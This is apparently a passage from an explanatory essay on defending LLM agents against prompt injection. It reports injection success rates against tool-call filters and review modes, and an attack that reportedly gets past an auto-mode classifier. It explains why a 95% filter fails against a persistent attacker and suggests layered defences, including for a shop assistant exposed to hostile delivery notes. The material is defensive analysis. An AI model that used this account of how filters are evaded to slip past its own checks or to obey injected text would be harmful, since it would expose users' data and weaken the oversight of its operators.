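Auto mode is itself a filter on tool calls, and the debate over it is much like the one over output filters. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with no such safeguard, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what a checker can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. The attackers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to any of these systems.

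Weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but he prefers to run agents without access to anything whose loss would do harm.

Willison's objection to guardrail products in general is that they claim to catch 95% of attacks, which in web security "is very much a failing grade". Costa and colleagues likewise argue that filters and model training give no strong assurance, and that banking and medicine need fixed guarantees. The arithmetic supports them when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

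1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a filter catches 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting at least one through after 14 attempts and a 92% chance after 50. Accidental leaks are different because nobody is searching for the gap, so a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 5% of the harm.

The argument for filters is that they can catch these ordinary failures with little effort, since a string search is fast and needs no change to the model. OWASP warns developers not to rely on secrecy, but it still prefers an independent check of the output to instructions in the system prompt. Willison criticises products that try to recognise attacks, and his criticism applies much less to a search for a known key, which only has to match an exact string.

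How much a company can rely on a filter depends on whether a stranger can put text in front of the model and what the company would lose if one attack succeeded. A help bot that reads only public pages and has no access to accounts can rely mainly on a filter, since the worst likely result is a leaked system prompt. An office assistant that reads outside email alongside internal files needs the redesign first, as does a coding agent with production credentials. A filter is a useful addition to those systems, but a company that treats it as the main defence assumes that no attacker will be persistent.

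The lamp shop falls in between. It should check permissions in the order lookup and refuse outside images, because otherwise one hostile delivery note could expose many customers' data. It can leave the £25 rule to a filter. The filter should also search for the shop's access keys, even though none should be in the context, because a match would show that another control had failed.
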